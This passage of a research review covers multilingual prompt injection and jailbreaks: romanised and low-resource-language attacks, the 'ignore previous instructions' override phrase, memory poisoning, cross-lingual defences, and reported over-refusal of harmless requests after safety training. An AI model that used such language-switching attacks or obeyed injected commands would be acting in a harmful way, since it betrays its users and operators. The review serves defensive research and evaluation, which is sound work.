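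*Script Gap* (2025) measured how well models sort medical messages in Indian languages by urgency. Romanised messages lowered GPT-4o's score from 78.5 to 75.9 and Qwen3-80B's from 78.2 to 70.5. When GPT-4o first converted the romanised messages back into their native script, the scores recovered to 80.1 and 78.0. Familiarity with the spelling seems to have affected comprehension more than the number of tokens did, probably because the models had much more practice with the native spelling. Qwen did worse on romanised messages even though romanising sharply cuts the token count on the Qwen2.5 tokeniser for every Indian language that Arimbur and colleagues measured.

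### Romanised requests and refusal

Script has a much larger effect on refusal. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into other languages, converted the translations into another script, and tested both versions on three small models. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests in Hindi succeeded 15% of the time in Devanagari and 99% in Latin letters. On Aya-Expanse-8B, the success rate for Korean requests rose from 14% to 98% after conversion.

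One of Ifebi and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the script itself determines how vulnerable a model is to transliteration. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanising it should change little apart from accents and other marks. Yet on Qwen2.5-7B the success rate in Yoruba fell from 75% to 0%, so something other than a change of script must have caused the drop.

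The scoring is more likely to be the problem. Ifebi and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever a safety classifier did not label the reply a refusal. They filtered out incoherent replies, but a fluent reply about something else could still count as a success.

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested what models write in such cases, using 200 harmful requests and changing only their script or spelling. It compared Arabic script with Arabizi (an informal Latin spelling), Devanagari with ITRANS (a fixed scheme for writing it in plain Latin characters), and ordinary English with Leetspeak (which replaces some letters with digits). The results are averages for ten open models and exclude a small share of unusable replies.

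| Writing system | Refused | Wrote about something else | Answered the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% |
| Devanagari | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| ITRANS | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Leetspeak | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% |

Refusals fell sharply, but off-topic text replaced most of them. Even replies that addressed the request were often harmless, and specific harmful content did not exceed 4.5% for any model in any rewritten form. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 99% result in "Minionese", failed to refuse 91% of the ITRANS requests but addressed only about 25% of them. Counting only missing refusals would therefore greatly overstate this model's vulnerability.

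Bin Safi found that the models' inability to read the text was only part of the explanation. They could work out what a request meant when told to, but often did not do so in ordinary use. In a separate test, models had to pick the meaning of a rewritten request from four similar options. Qwen3-4B got 96.5% right for ITRANS, yet it refused or answered only 16% of the same requests when they came as ordinary prompts. Asking a model to convert the text into the native script and then answer its own conversion often restored refusal. With Gemma-3-4B and ITRANS, refusals rose from 34% to 86%.

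This may change as models improve. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the study, addressed more Arabizi requests than any other model and gave specific harmful answers to them most often, though only 4.0% of the time.

### Override commands in romanised text

These refusal results all concern harmful requests that came directly from the user. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) ran a test somewhat closer to injection. They took harmless passages in 12 South Asian languages and wrapped them in commands such as "ignore previous instructions" or a demand for a particular output format. The model had to state in JSON whether it would refuse, comply or abstain, and an attack counted as successful if the model answered "comply".

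In "IndicJR", romanising cut the average attack success rate across 12 models from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% in Latin letters. This result and the seemingly opposite one in "Minionese" could both come from models understanding romanised text poorly, because the two studies score confusion in opposite ways. "Minionese" counts an attack as successful when the model misses the point of the request and writes about something else. "IndicJR" counts a confused model's invalid JSON as abstaining, so the attack fails.

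Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop partly to tokenisation, citing correlations of about 0.3 between success rates and measures of romanisation and fragmentation. A correlation of that size accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. Results from two of their models are evidence against this explanation. Romanised text takes far fewer tokens on Qwen's tokeniser and, for most Indian languages, far more on Sarvam-1's, yet romanising barely changed the success rates of Qwen 1.5 and Sarvam-1. However, Sarvam-1's scores are weak evidence because it gave valid JSON in under a fifth of its replies.

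"IndicJR" is also not a true injection test, because the command and the passage arrive in the same prompt and neither has authority over the other. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) does study injection in the files an AI agent uses to learn how to do a task. It translated malicious instructions into Spanish and Japanese to cover a Latin and a non-Latin script. But the two languages differ in far more than script, so any gap in results between them could have several causes.

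If Bin Safi's findings carry over to injection, a model would often fail to act on a romanised command hidden in a web page, and would therefore look safe. But users who type romanised Hindi would be at risk, because the model might follow their requests less reliably than an English command on a page it reads.

### Language directions and token geometry

A model can tell languages apart even when they share a script. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to identify five languages in six models. Four of the languages (English, Spanish, French and German) share an alphabet. Before the first layer, the probes did about as well as guessing. After it, their average accuracy was between 93% and 99.8%, depending on the model. Information about language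 is therefore available to the model almost from the start, which fits the finding in XIH-Bench that a change of language helps even between Spanish and French.

Kim and Lee also argue that training data, more than script, shapes how a model represents languages. Each of their probes learns a direction in the model's internal space for each language. Kim and Lee assigned every token in the vocabulary to the closest direction, then measured what share of the tokens assigned to each language belonged to it. For Chinese, the share was 16.43% in models trained on a lot of Chinese and 3.90% in models trained mainly on English.

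That comparison is weaker than it looks. The models with more Chinese training, all from the Qwen family, also have many more Chinese tokens in their vocabularies, so even a random direction would pick up more of them. For Spanish, French and German, the check depends on accented characters, so it misses words without accents. Kim and Lee leave the effect of the tokeniser to future work. The finding that probes easily identify the language is more solid, but it does not show that this information affects which instruction the model follows.

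### Changing the tokens and nothing else

No study appears to have varied tokenisation alone while measuring injection. The attack on Gemini that used misspelt words comes closest, because misspelt words split into unusual tokens. But the spelling changed along with the tokens, and the search kept whichever version worked best.

With an open model, researchers could change the tokens without changing the text. A tokeniser normally turns "newest" into one token, but the model also accepts "new" followed by "est", or six separate letters. Researchers could split an injected English command as finely as a tokeniser splits Odia, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and then test the same split command as a request from the user. If the model obeyed the user as reliably as it did with normal tokens but followed the injected command more often, the splitting would be helping the attack. If it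 obeyed both less often, the splitting would be hurting comprehension. To measure how much of any change came from length alone, researchers could also test the command in normal tokens, with harmless filler to match the length.

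## Amount of training in a language and the ability to follow an injected instruction

More training in a language could strengthen the boundary between instructions and data by making the model better at identifying who has authority. It could also weaken the boundary by making the model more likely to follow any instruction in that language. Both effects can occur at once. An injected command succeeds only if the model can carry it out and treats it as an instruction to follow.

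Let $c$ be the share of commands in a language that the model carries out when the user gives them openly. Let $f$ be the share of those same commands that it also carries out when they arrive in a web page or email. If the model never does for an attacker what it couldn't do for the user, the attack success rate is:

$$s = c \times f$$

Training in the language should raise $c$, and it may lower $f$ if the model gets better at telling where a command came from. These numbers are invented:

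| Training in the language | $c$ | $f$ | Attack success $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Moderate | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| A lot | 95% | 20% | 19% |

Attacks succeed about equally often in the top and bottom rows, but the model in the top row is safe only because it misunderstands the injected instructions. The danger is greatest in the middle, where the model understands most commands and still follows most of the injected ones.

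### Capability and resistance in English

*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of injected commands that make agents leak data, argues that better instruction following can increase compliance with injected commands, and that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry them all out. The last claim is true only of a model that obeys everything it reads, because a model that perfectly followed an operator's rule to ignore commands in web pages would be immune to them.

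In comparisons between models, the more capable ones are not consistently more or less likely to follow injected instructions. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) concluded that a model's resistance to injection does not necessarily correlate with its size or its skill at following instructions. On a newer benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), indirect injections compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%, and the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. GPT-5-Nano may have been too weak to complete some of the attacks, while GPT-5.4 may have resisted them better.

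The clearest evidence of both effects comes from jailbreaks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters. Plain harmful requests succeeded less often against models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (the correlation between score and attack success was −0.71). An attack spread over several turns of conversation succeeded more often against those models (+0.54). More capable models apparently detect obvious attacks more easily but are also more likely to follow complicated ones.

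### How instruction following varies by language

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin et al., 2024) tested 14 models on three-turn conversations in eight languages, using instructions that a program can check, such as ending with an exact phrase. On the first turn, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 80.1% in English and 58.7% in Hindi, and Qwen-2.5 72B averaged 88.1% and 68.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview did slightly better in Hindi (87.1%) than in English (85.6%).

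The amount of training text does not fully explain these results. By the third turn, 11 of the 14 models scored lower in Russian than in Hindi, although the web has far more Russian text. Something in the Russian prompts or the automatic checks may have caused this, because all nine models tested in a later benchmark scored higher in Russian than in Hindi.

For that benchmark, XIFBench, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 465 instructions with several requirements each and translated them into five languages. They left any attached material, such as code, unchanged. The table shows how often models met every requirement of an instruction.

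| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 73.3% | 69.2% | 73.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.1% | 53.0% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.9% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 67.7% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 51.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 27.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.9% | 57.3% | 41.0% | 21.1% | 1.1% |

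Qwen-2.5-72B is slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at following instructions in English, but about four times worse in Swahili. It could easily look safer than Claude in an injection test with Swahili commands because it may fail to follow them. GPT-4o's lead is less certain than it looks because GPT-4o also helped write the instructions and judged all the answers.

These figures understate how many injected commands a model could follow, since an attacker usually wants one simple thing. Llama-3.1-8B met all the requirements of only 9.7% of Swahili instructions, but it met 38.6% of the individual requirements. Qwen-2.5-7B met only 10.0% of the individual requirements, so a low attack success rate in Swahili would be almost no evidence that it resists injection.

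The gap is much smaller in recent large models. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared English with 14 Indic languages on the same 321 prompts. GPT-5 followed 95.0% of the prompts in English and an average of 88.9% in the other languages, with a low of 80.4% in Sanskrit. Llama-3.1-8B followed 81.6% in English and an average of 38.2% in the others. Some of the gap on such benchmarks comes from translation. The paper cites earlier work in which machine-translated tests understated accuracy by 7% to 22% compared with tests adapted to each language.

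*IFMTBench* (2026) isolates the language of the instruction more cleanly. It gives models translation tasks with extra constraints and changes only the language of the instruction, keeping the source text and target language the same. Across seven instruction languages, the scores of Qwen3.5 0.8B varied by 26.9%, and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.3%. Models as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro will understand an injected command about equally well in any of these languages, so failing to understand it will no longer protect them.

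### How instruction following spreads between languages

A model can follow commands in a language that was absent from its instruction tuning. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, using Google's PaLM 2, which was pretrained on hundreds of languages. They tuned a separate copy of the model in each of 12 languages, using the same few thousand examples. They then compared each copy with the one tuned in the test language, on a scale where 50 meant the two were equally good. The copy tuned only on Hindi had the lowest average, but it scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages.

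Replacing 1% of the English examples with 40 examples spread over 11 other languages, or fewer than four per language, clearly improved instruction following in those languages. When the tuning data included only five other languages, scores also rose in six languages it left out. A year earlier, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* that, for the same computing budget, one model tuned on several languages did as well as or better than a separate model for each.

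Larger experiments have since confirmed that a small amount of data in a language helps a lot, but they also found limits. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) started with 10,000 English examples and added up to 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving at instruction following after about 400 examples per language. It remained worse in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which the tuning data left out, and adding more data did not close that gap. A 35-billion-parameter model did about as well when tuned on English alone as when tuned with the extra languages.

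Instruction tuning seems to teach a model a general habit of following instructions, which it then applies in any language it understands. An attacker can therefore write instructions in a language that the developer never used for tuning. The habit of ignoring commands from the wrong source may not spread to other languages as easily, depending on the model's multilingual safety training.

### Pretraining data and tuning data

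Published studies rarely separate the effect of pretraining data from that of instruction-tuning data. Developers seldom disclose how much of each language either dataset contains, and a language with little text online usually has few instruction examples too. Li and colleagues, for example, group languages by a general ranking of available resources, not by the data each model was trained on.

Shaham and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.22) between a language's share of PaLM 2's pretraining data and how well tuning in that language transferred to others. This does not show that pretraining matters little for how well the model follows commands in a language, because the correlation only concerns how useful the language is as a source of tuning examples.

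Shimabucoro and colleagues came closer to separating the two by giving the same tuning data to models with different pretraining. The extra languages narrowed the gap with English by 6.8% in a 7-billion-parameter model from the multilingual Aya family and by 12.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that Llama gained more because its pretraining included less multilingual text, though the models also differ in other ways.

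Jayakumar and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison in the other direction, because Llama-3.3-70B probably shares its pretraining with Llama-3.1-70B and differs only in later training. The average score in the Indic languages rose from 60.6% for the older model to 72.0% for the newer one, while the English score rose only from 88.5% to 91.6%. If the pretraining is the same, later training alone can make a model follow instructions much more reliably in languages it could already partly handle.

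*The Language Barrier* (2024) compared how models responded to harmful requests before and after safety training. Before the training, they answered malicious prompts about as readily in every language. Afterwards, they were more harmful in low-resource languages because the training had helped less there. But irrelevant answers in those languages were already a problem after pretraining. If injection works similarly, pretraining mostly determines whether a model can carry out an injected command, and later training determines whether it resists. No study appears to have tested this.

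### When confusion looks like safety

Wang and colleagues put the same 70 harmful questions to their 59 small models in seven languages. On average, attacks succeeded about 39% of the time in English, 7% in Bengali and 6% in Swahili. They attribute the low rates to the models' lack of ability in those languages, which must be right for many of the models. MobileLLaMA-1.4B, which officially supports only English, gave harmful answers to 77.1% of the questions in English and 2.9% in Bengali. A model that refuses so little in English is unlikely to have learned to refuse in Bengali.

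Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 22.9% of prompts in English and to none in Bengali. Inability to follow Bengali instructions is a poor explanation, because the same model fully followed 62.6% of Bengali prompts on Jayakumar and colleagues' benchmark. The model may refuse well in Bengali, or harmful Bengali answers may have been missed by the classifier that scored the replies, a version of Llama 2, which is an older model trained mostly on English.

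The scoring method can determine the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) used several methods to score attacks in low-resource languages on three models. Keyword matching gave success rates of 92% to 100%, while an evaluator based on Qwen3 gave 0% to 6%. Keyword methods usually look for refusal phrases, so they can count a confused reply as a success, as the scoring in "Minionese" can.

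*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by sorting replies into harmful, refused and "deflected" (neither), much as Bin Safi did. Averaged over 16 models, the share of harmful replies was almost the same in English (15.8%) and six African languages (17.2%), but refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%.

Their results also show that, with prompts written for African settings, harmful replies in English fell from 38.5% for Grok-3 to 23.6% for Grok-4.3, while those in Amharic rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Deflections in Amharic fell from about 50% to 27%. The newer model apparently gave more harmful replies in Amharic because it understood more of the language.

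These labels are not fully reliable. GPT-4.1, which assigned them, agreed with the majority of native speakers on 79.8% of replies in Swahili but only 57.0% in Amharic. Deflection also does not always indicate confusion, since Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the prompts in English.

A model may also understand a request but be unable to write a good answer in the same language. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), attacks using Punjabi requests for help with illegal activity succeeded 68.9% of the time, and 82.2% when an added instruction made the model answer in English. A model's poor written Punjabi offers little protection against an injected command to send an email or delete a file, because the model can do either without writing Punjabi.

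### Native speakers and machine translation

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) report that the average jailbreak rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8% between two conditions. They conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but the conditions differed in much more than translation.

The 59.8% comes from automated tests, in which software sent the models 55 scripted conversations that had worked as jailbreaks in English and had been put into the other languages with Google Translate. The 75.8% comes from tests by people fluent in each language, who corrected the opening message and then carried on the conversation themselves, adapting to the replies. They could send up to ten messages and stopped as soon as they judged a reply harmful. They also tested only three models, while the automated figures appear to average seven, including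 Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant.

| Language | Automated script | Human conversation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Success in English rose by 15.3 points, even though there was no translation to correct. IsiZulu, isiXhosa and Kiswahili gained less, and only Afrikaans gained more. Human persistence and the choice of models could therefore account for most of the increase. The Kiswahili figure depends on a single translator.

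Marx and Dunaiski also found a correlation of up to 0.92 between translation quality and success in the automated test. But Afrikaans and Kiswahili, which had the best translations, also have about ten times as much web text as isiZulu and isiXhosa, so the models may have known those two languages better. In isiZulu and isiXhosa, the models also gave more irrelevant or garbled replies, which could come from bad translation, poor comprehension or both. Either way, Marx and Dunaiski are probably right that the low automated rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa do not show stronger safety.

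There is little direct evidence on injection. In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), indirect injections succeeded in 5 of 16 trials with English prompts, 1 of 16 with Tamil prompts, and 5 of 15 with Tanglish, a mix of Tamil and English. The Tamil result is consistent with poor comprehension of Tamil, but a gap that large between Tamil and English would arise by chance about one time in six.

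### Correcting for comprehension

Researchers can also estimate $f$ from the control for comprehension, in which they give the model the same command openly as a user's request. They compute the injection success rate only on the commands that the model carried out for the user.

In this invented example, a model faces the same 100 commands in two languages.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
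| Commands carried out for the user | 95 | 40 |
| Of those, also carried out when injected | 38 | 24 |
| Uncorrected attack success | 38 of 100 (38%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Corrected attack success | 38 of 95 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The boundary is weaker in Language B, because the model obeys most of the injected commands that it can carry out in that language. Without the correction, the model looks safer there.

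Akinode and colleagues' jailbreak figures allow a rough version of this with real data. Grok-3 gave harmful replies to 32.8% of prompts in English and 31.5% in the African languages, so it looked slightly safer in the African languages. Without the deflected replies, the rates are about 36% in English and 41% in the African languages. GPT-3.5's rates rise from 39.9% and 38.1% to about 41% and 68%. But Grok-4 remains safer in the African languages after the same adjustment, so incomprehension does not explain every low rate.

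The corrected rate is also biased, because the commands that a model can carry out in a weak language are probably the simplest ones, which may also be the easiest to inject. Suppose that the model can carry out all 40 of the Language B commands in Language A too, and that 22 of them succeed in Language A when injected. The fair comparison is then 55% in Language A with 60% in Language B, and most of the apparent difference between the languages came from how hard the commands were. Researchers should therefore compare languages on the commands that the model can carry out in both.

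The same problem affects any study that discards unusable replies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) warns that its results for some languages come from fewer replies, which are not a random sample. One of its models, Apertus-70B, got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts.

The open request also has to be a fair test of ability. The command should appear alongside the same long document in both conditions, since a model may understand a sentence on its own but miss it in a web page. The command should be harmless, because a model that refuses a user's request to delete files would seem unable to understand it. Each command also needs several runs, so that a single lucky success doesn't count as ability.

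The uncorrected rate is still the better measure of the danger a Swahili-speaking user faces today, but the corrected rate is more useful for predicting what will happen when the next model understands Swahili.

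## Defences trained in one language and tested in others

When researchers train a defence in one language and attack in another, the protection tends to carry over, at least if the model knows the second language reasonably well. This mostly goes against the explanation that the boundary is weak in some languages because safety training never covered them, which predicts that the defence would leave those languages exposed. But most of this evidence is about refusing harmful requests, and a model can learn to refuse without learning to ignore commands from the wrong source.

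### Defensive tokens trained in Portuguese

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, make a model resist injection by putting five new tokens, which correspond to no word, in front of the input. The tokens' embeddings start as random vectors. Training adjusts only those vectors, about 20,000 numbers, and does not change the model's billions of parameters.

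Each training example has an instruction and some data. The team records the answer $y$ that the undefended model gives to the clean example, then inserts an injected command into the data in half of the examples. If $x$ is the resulting input, $t$ the new vectors and $\theta$ the frozen parameters, training adjusts $t$ to minimise:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid [t; x])$$

Training therefore adjusts the tokens so that the model answers as if the injected command weren't there. In English, they cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to 0.24% on the largest benchmark, averaged over four models. Attacks optimised by a program using the model's weights still worked 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2%.

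In *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models*, Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina (2026) trained tokens of this kind on questions that Brazilian patients had asked doctors, with all the injections in Portuguese. They then tested three small models on 4,375 other questions, each containing an injected command to say exactly "Hacked!" or its translation. The operator's instruction and the patient's question stayed in Portuguese, so only the injected command changed language. The table shows attack success rates without and with the tokens.

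| Language of the command | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 18.4% → 3.9% | 99.6% → 3.5% | 53.6% → 18.5% |
| Spanish | 4.5% → 0.5% | 44.3% → 0.2% | 61.1% → 26.0% |
| French | 5.7% → 3.3% | 48.2% → 3.4% | 47.3% → 16.3% |
| English | 9.9% → 1.2% | 99.2% → 1.7% | 67.0% → 15.4% |
| German | 1.2% → 0.1% | 47.1% → 0.4% | 44.7% → 18.4% |

The tokens helped in every language on every model. They even worked slightly better in English than in Portuguese, cutting attack success by 77% to 98% depending on the model, compared with 65% to 96% in Portuguese. The defence was weaker on Phi-4 Mini, which still followed many of the commands. Language had little to do with this, since the model followed many of them in Portuguese too.

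The command is harmless, so its source is the only reason to ignore it. That makes this the most direct evidence that a defence based on source can transfer between languages. But the same seven types of attack appear in training and testing, and the paper describes only one phrase that the attacker wants the model to say. The tokens may therefore have taught the models only to never say "Hacked!", or to disregard anything that follows the patient's question. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in English by testing on injections that had not appeared in training. Fuziwara Filho and colleagues also don't report how well the defended models answered the patients.

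Without the tokens, Qwen obeyed almost every command in Portuguese and English but fewer than half in the other three languages. Poor comprehension does not explain the low Spanish rate. When the command appeared directly after the question, Qwen obeyed it 7.8% of the time in Spanish and 99.2% in English, but when the Spanish version began by cancelling the previous order, the rate was 93.3%. Each of these figures seems to rest on a single machine-translated sentence, so the wording may matter more than the language.

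The scoring may also overstate resistance to French and German commands. A program looked for "hack" in the answers to Portuguese, Spanish and English commands, but for "pirat" after French commands and "gehackt" after German ones. A model that obeyed the German command by writing "Hackeado!", which would be natural in a Portuguese conversation, would count as having resisted.

All five languages use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text. A harder test would keep the Portuguese tokens and inject a different harmless command in Hindi or Swahili.

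### A detector for English and Bangla

A detector reads the text before the model does and estimates whether it contains an injection. Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026), in *MIPIAD*, built one for English and Bangla. It uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with some added parameters that they trained to output the probability of an injection. A simpler classifier looks only at which short strings of characters a text contains, giving more weight to strings that are rare in other texts. The detector's score is a weighted average of the two probabilities:

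$$p = \alpha\, p_{\text{model}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{strings}}$$

Muhtadi and Tazwar chose the weight $\alpha$ using data held back from training. If the score is high enough, the system adds a security notice in both languages to the model's prompt, but the model still reads the document.

The examples come from English attack templates inserted into emails, tables, articles and code. For the Bangla half, software translated both the attacks and the surrounding material. The test attacks belong to different categories from the training attacks, which makes it harder for the detector to succeed by memorising the training attacks.

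The detector's AUROC was 0.935, meaning that it gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text 93.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its F1 score was 0.92, a measure that combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 differed by 5.2 points between English and Bangla.

The F1 score is inflated because attacks made up 71% of the test texts. Another model in the study scored 0.83 by flagging every text. The combined detector's figures imply that it flagged about 11% of harmless texts. If one web page in 1,000 contained an injection, the detector would usually catch it, but would also flag about 114 harmless pages.

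Muhtadi and Tazwar then tested how well the detector protected seven language models. Average attack success fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and by less in Bangla, from 26.0% to 20.2%. The difference was greatest for Qwen3.5-9B, where attack success fell from 41.1% to 10.7% in English but only from 45.0% to 32.7% in Bangla. Even the English result is a limited success, because across both languages the share of attacks in which Qwen3.5-9B both resisted and finished the user's task fell from 19% to 2%.

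Translated training data limits what these results can show. The string classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.84, and Muhtadi and Tazwar take this kind of result as a sign that the templates leave recognisable traces in the text. The detector's data included no attacks written by Bangla speakers, which would contain different traces. Translation may also have weakened the commands. BanglaLLaMA, a model adapted to Bangla, followed 41.1% of the English attacks and 26.0% of the Bangla attacks.

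The detector was trained on both English and Bangla, so its Bangla results are not evidence of transfer. Muhtadi and Tazwar could test for transfer by training the same detector on English alone and trying it on Bangla. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) describes a similar test of a jailbreak detector, which caught between 83.3% and 100% of jailbreaks in a language left out of its training. With three languages left out at once, it caught more than 97%. These results are encouraging, but a jailbreak detector can look for harmful intent, which many injected commands lack.

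### Defensive prompts and foreign documents

Developers can also tell a model to distrust outside text. *Hidden in Memory* tested this on its documents in 20 languages, with the planted attack always in English. One defence was a rule in the system prompt against following instructions in outside content to store memories. Software had repeatedly rewritten this rule to withstand attacks. Another defence combined a simpler rule with tags that marked the document as untrusted and a reminder after the document.

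The table shows how often the assistant stored the false memory when the attacker had developed the attack against the defence. The English figures are for false entries about the user's preferences and beliefs, which most closely match the multilingual test.

| Model | Optimised rule, English | Optimised rule, 20 languages | Simple rule and tags, English | Simple rule and tags, 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
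| GPT-5.4 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 26.4% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.6% | 55.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.2% | 17.0% | 56.4% | 54.0% |

The model and the defence mattered far more than the language of the document. The optimised rule protected Kimi poorly and the tags protected it well, both in English and in the other languages. The main exception is GPT-5.4, where the rule and tags failed almost twice as often on foreign-language documents as on English ones, a difference too large to be chance with 200 documents. But with the optimised rule, GPT-5.5 did better on foreign-language documents than on English ones, so protection does not generally weaken outside English.

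The tests of these defences used English attacks. The results are therefore reassuring about an English command hidden in a Burmese article, but the defences might work differently against a Burmese command.

The same study used language models to scan documents for injections. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged every attack in the foreign-language documents and raised no false alarms. It located the injected text in 98.5% of them, compared with about 96% in English documents. Qwen-3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-20B also located attacks best in the foreign-language set. An English command may be easier to find when the text around it is in another language, but most of the foreign-language documents were news articles, which may be easier to search than patents or code.

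Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, studied automated guards that approve or block an agent's actions. They found that small guards judge less consistently as the language of the user's request gets rarer, while frontier guards barely change.

### GPT-4 in 2023

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) is a major source of the idea that safety training fails outside English. The researchers used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. The English requests succeeded less than 1% of the time. The 79% usually quoted for low-resource languages is the share of requests that worked in at least one of four such languages. Individually, the success rates were 53.1% for Zulu, 43.1% for Scots Gaelic, 28.9% for Hmong and 16.0% for Guarani. The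 combined figure for the four high-resource languages other than English was 11.0%.

Comprehension affects this ranking too, and Hmong looked safer than Zulu mainly because GPT-4 understood it less well. About two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request. With unclear replies excluded, GPT-4 complied with 86% of the requests in Hmong and 76% in Zulu.

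Yong and colleagues blamed safety training that didn't generalise to some languages the model could use. They acknowledged that they had shown how the attack works but not why, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because some much smaller open models refuse nearly all such requests in dozens of languages.

### Safety training from templates

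Safety training in many languages needs harmful requests in those languages, but well-trained models often refuse to translate them. *How I Aligned Your Model*, from October 2026, avoids this problem by removing the harmful part first. A model replaces the dangerous words in an English request with a labelled blank, such as "illicit substance", and translates the harmless sentence that remains. It then fills the blank directly in the new language.

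Harmful fillings produce requests that the model should refuse. Harmless fillings produce requests with nearly the same wording that the model should answer, which makes it less likely to refuse everything that sounds suspicious. Some fillings name local groups or events that a translation from English would miss. Other models check the results. The team produced more than a million examples in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests.

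The team trained several models on refusals and helpful answers, then on pairs of the models' own answers in which one was better than the other. It tested the models on a separate set of 200 harmful requests in 60 languages, including 16 languages that were absent from the safety training. The table gives average attack success for translated requests, excluding English.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 held-out languages |
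|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The defence clearly worked in the held-out languages too. Many of them have close relatives in the training set, such as Croatian for Bosnian and Hindi for Urdu, which makes the test easier. But Basque and Georgian have none, and attack success on Apertus-8B still fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and to 1.3% in Georgian.

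On Apertus-8B, the exceptions are Zulu, where attack success fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and Hausa, where it fell from 11.1% to 6.9%. The other 14 held-out languages average 1.4%, hardly worse than the trained ones. On Olmo-3-7B, attack success rose in Amharic from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was a trained language. This may be because the model started giving usable answers in Amharic, rather than because it refused less often.

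This comparison is between each model before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from covering 44 languages. More safety training in English alone might have achieved some of it. *AnchorRep* (2026) gives limited evidence for this. Its defence strengthens refusal using a pattern in the model's activations derived from English prompts. On Mistral-7B, it cut harmful answers from 12 to 2 in 100 in Spanish and from 5 to 2 in 100 in Chinese. Llama-3-8B, which already refused nearly everything, hardly changed.

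After training from templates, Olmo-3-7B also refused more harmless requests on the multilingual test (19.8%, up from 2.7%), although Apertus-8B refused fewer. These rates may overstate unnecessary refusals, because the human reviewers agreed that the "harmless" requests were harmless only 65% of the time.

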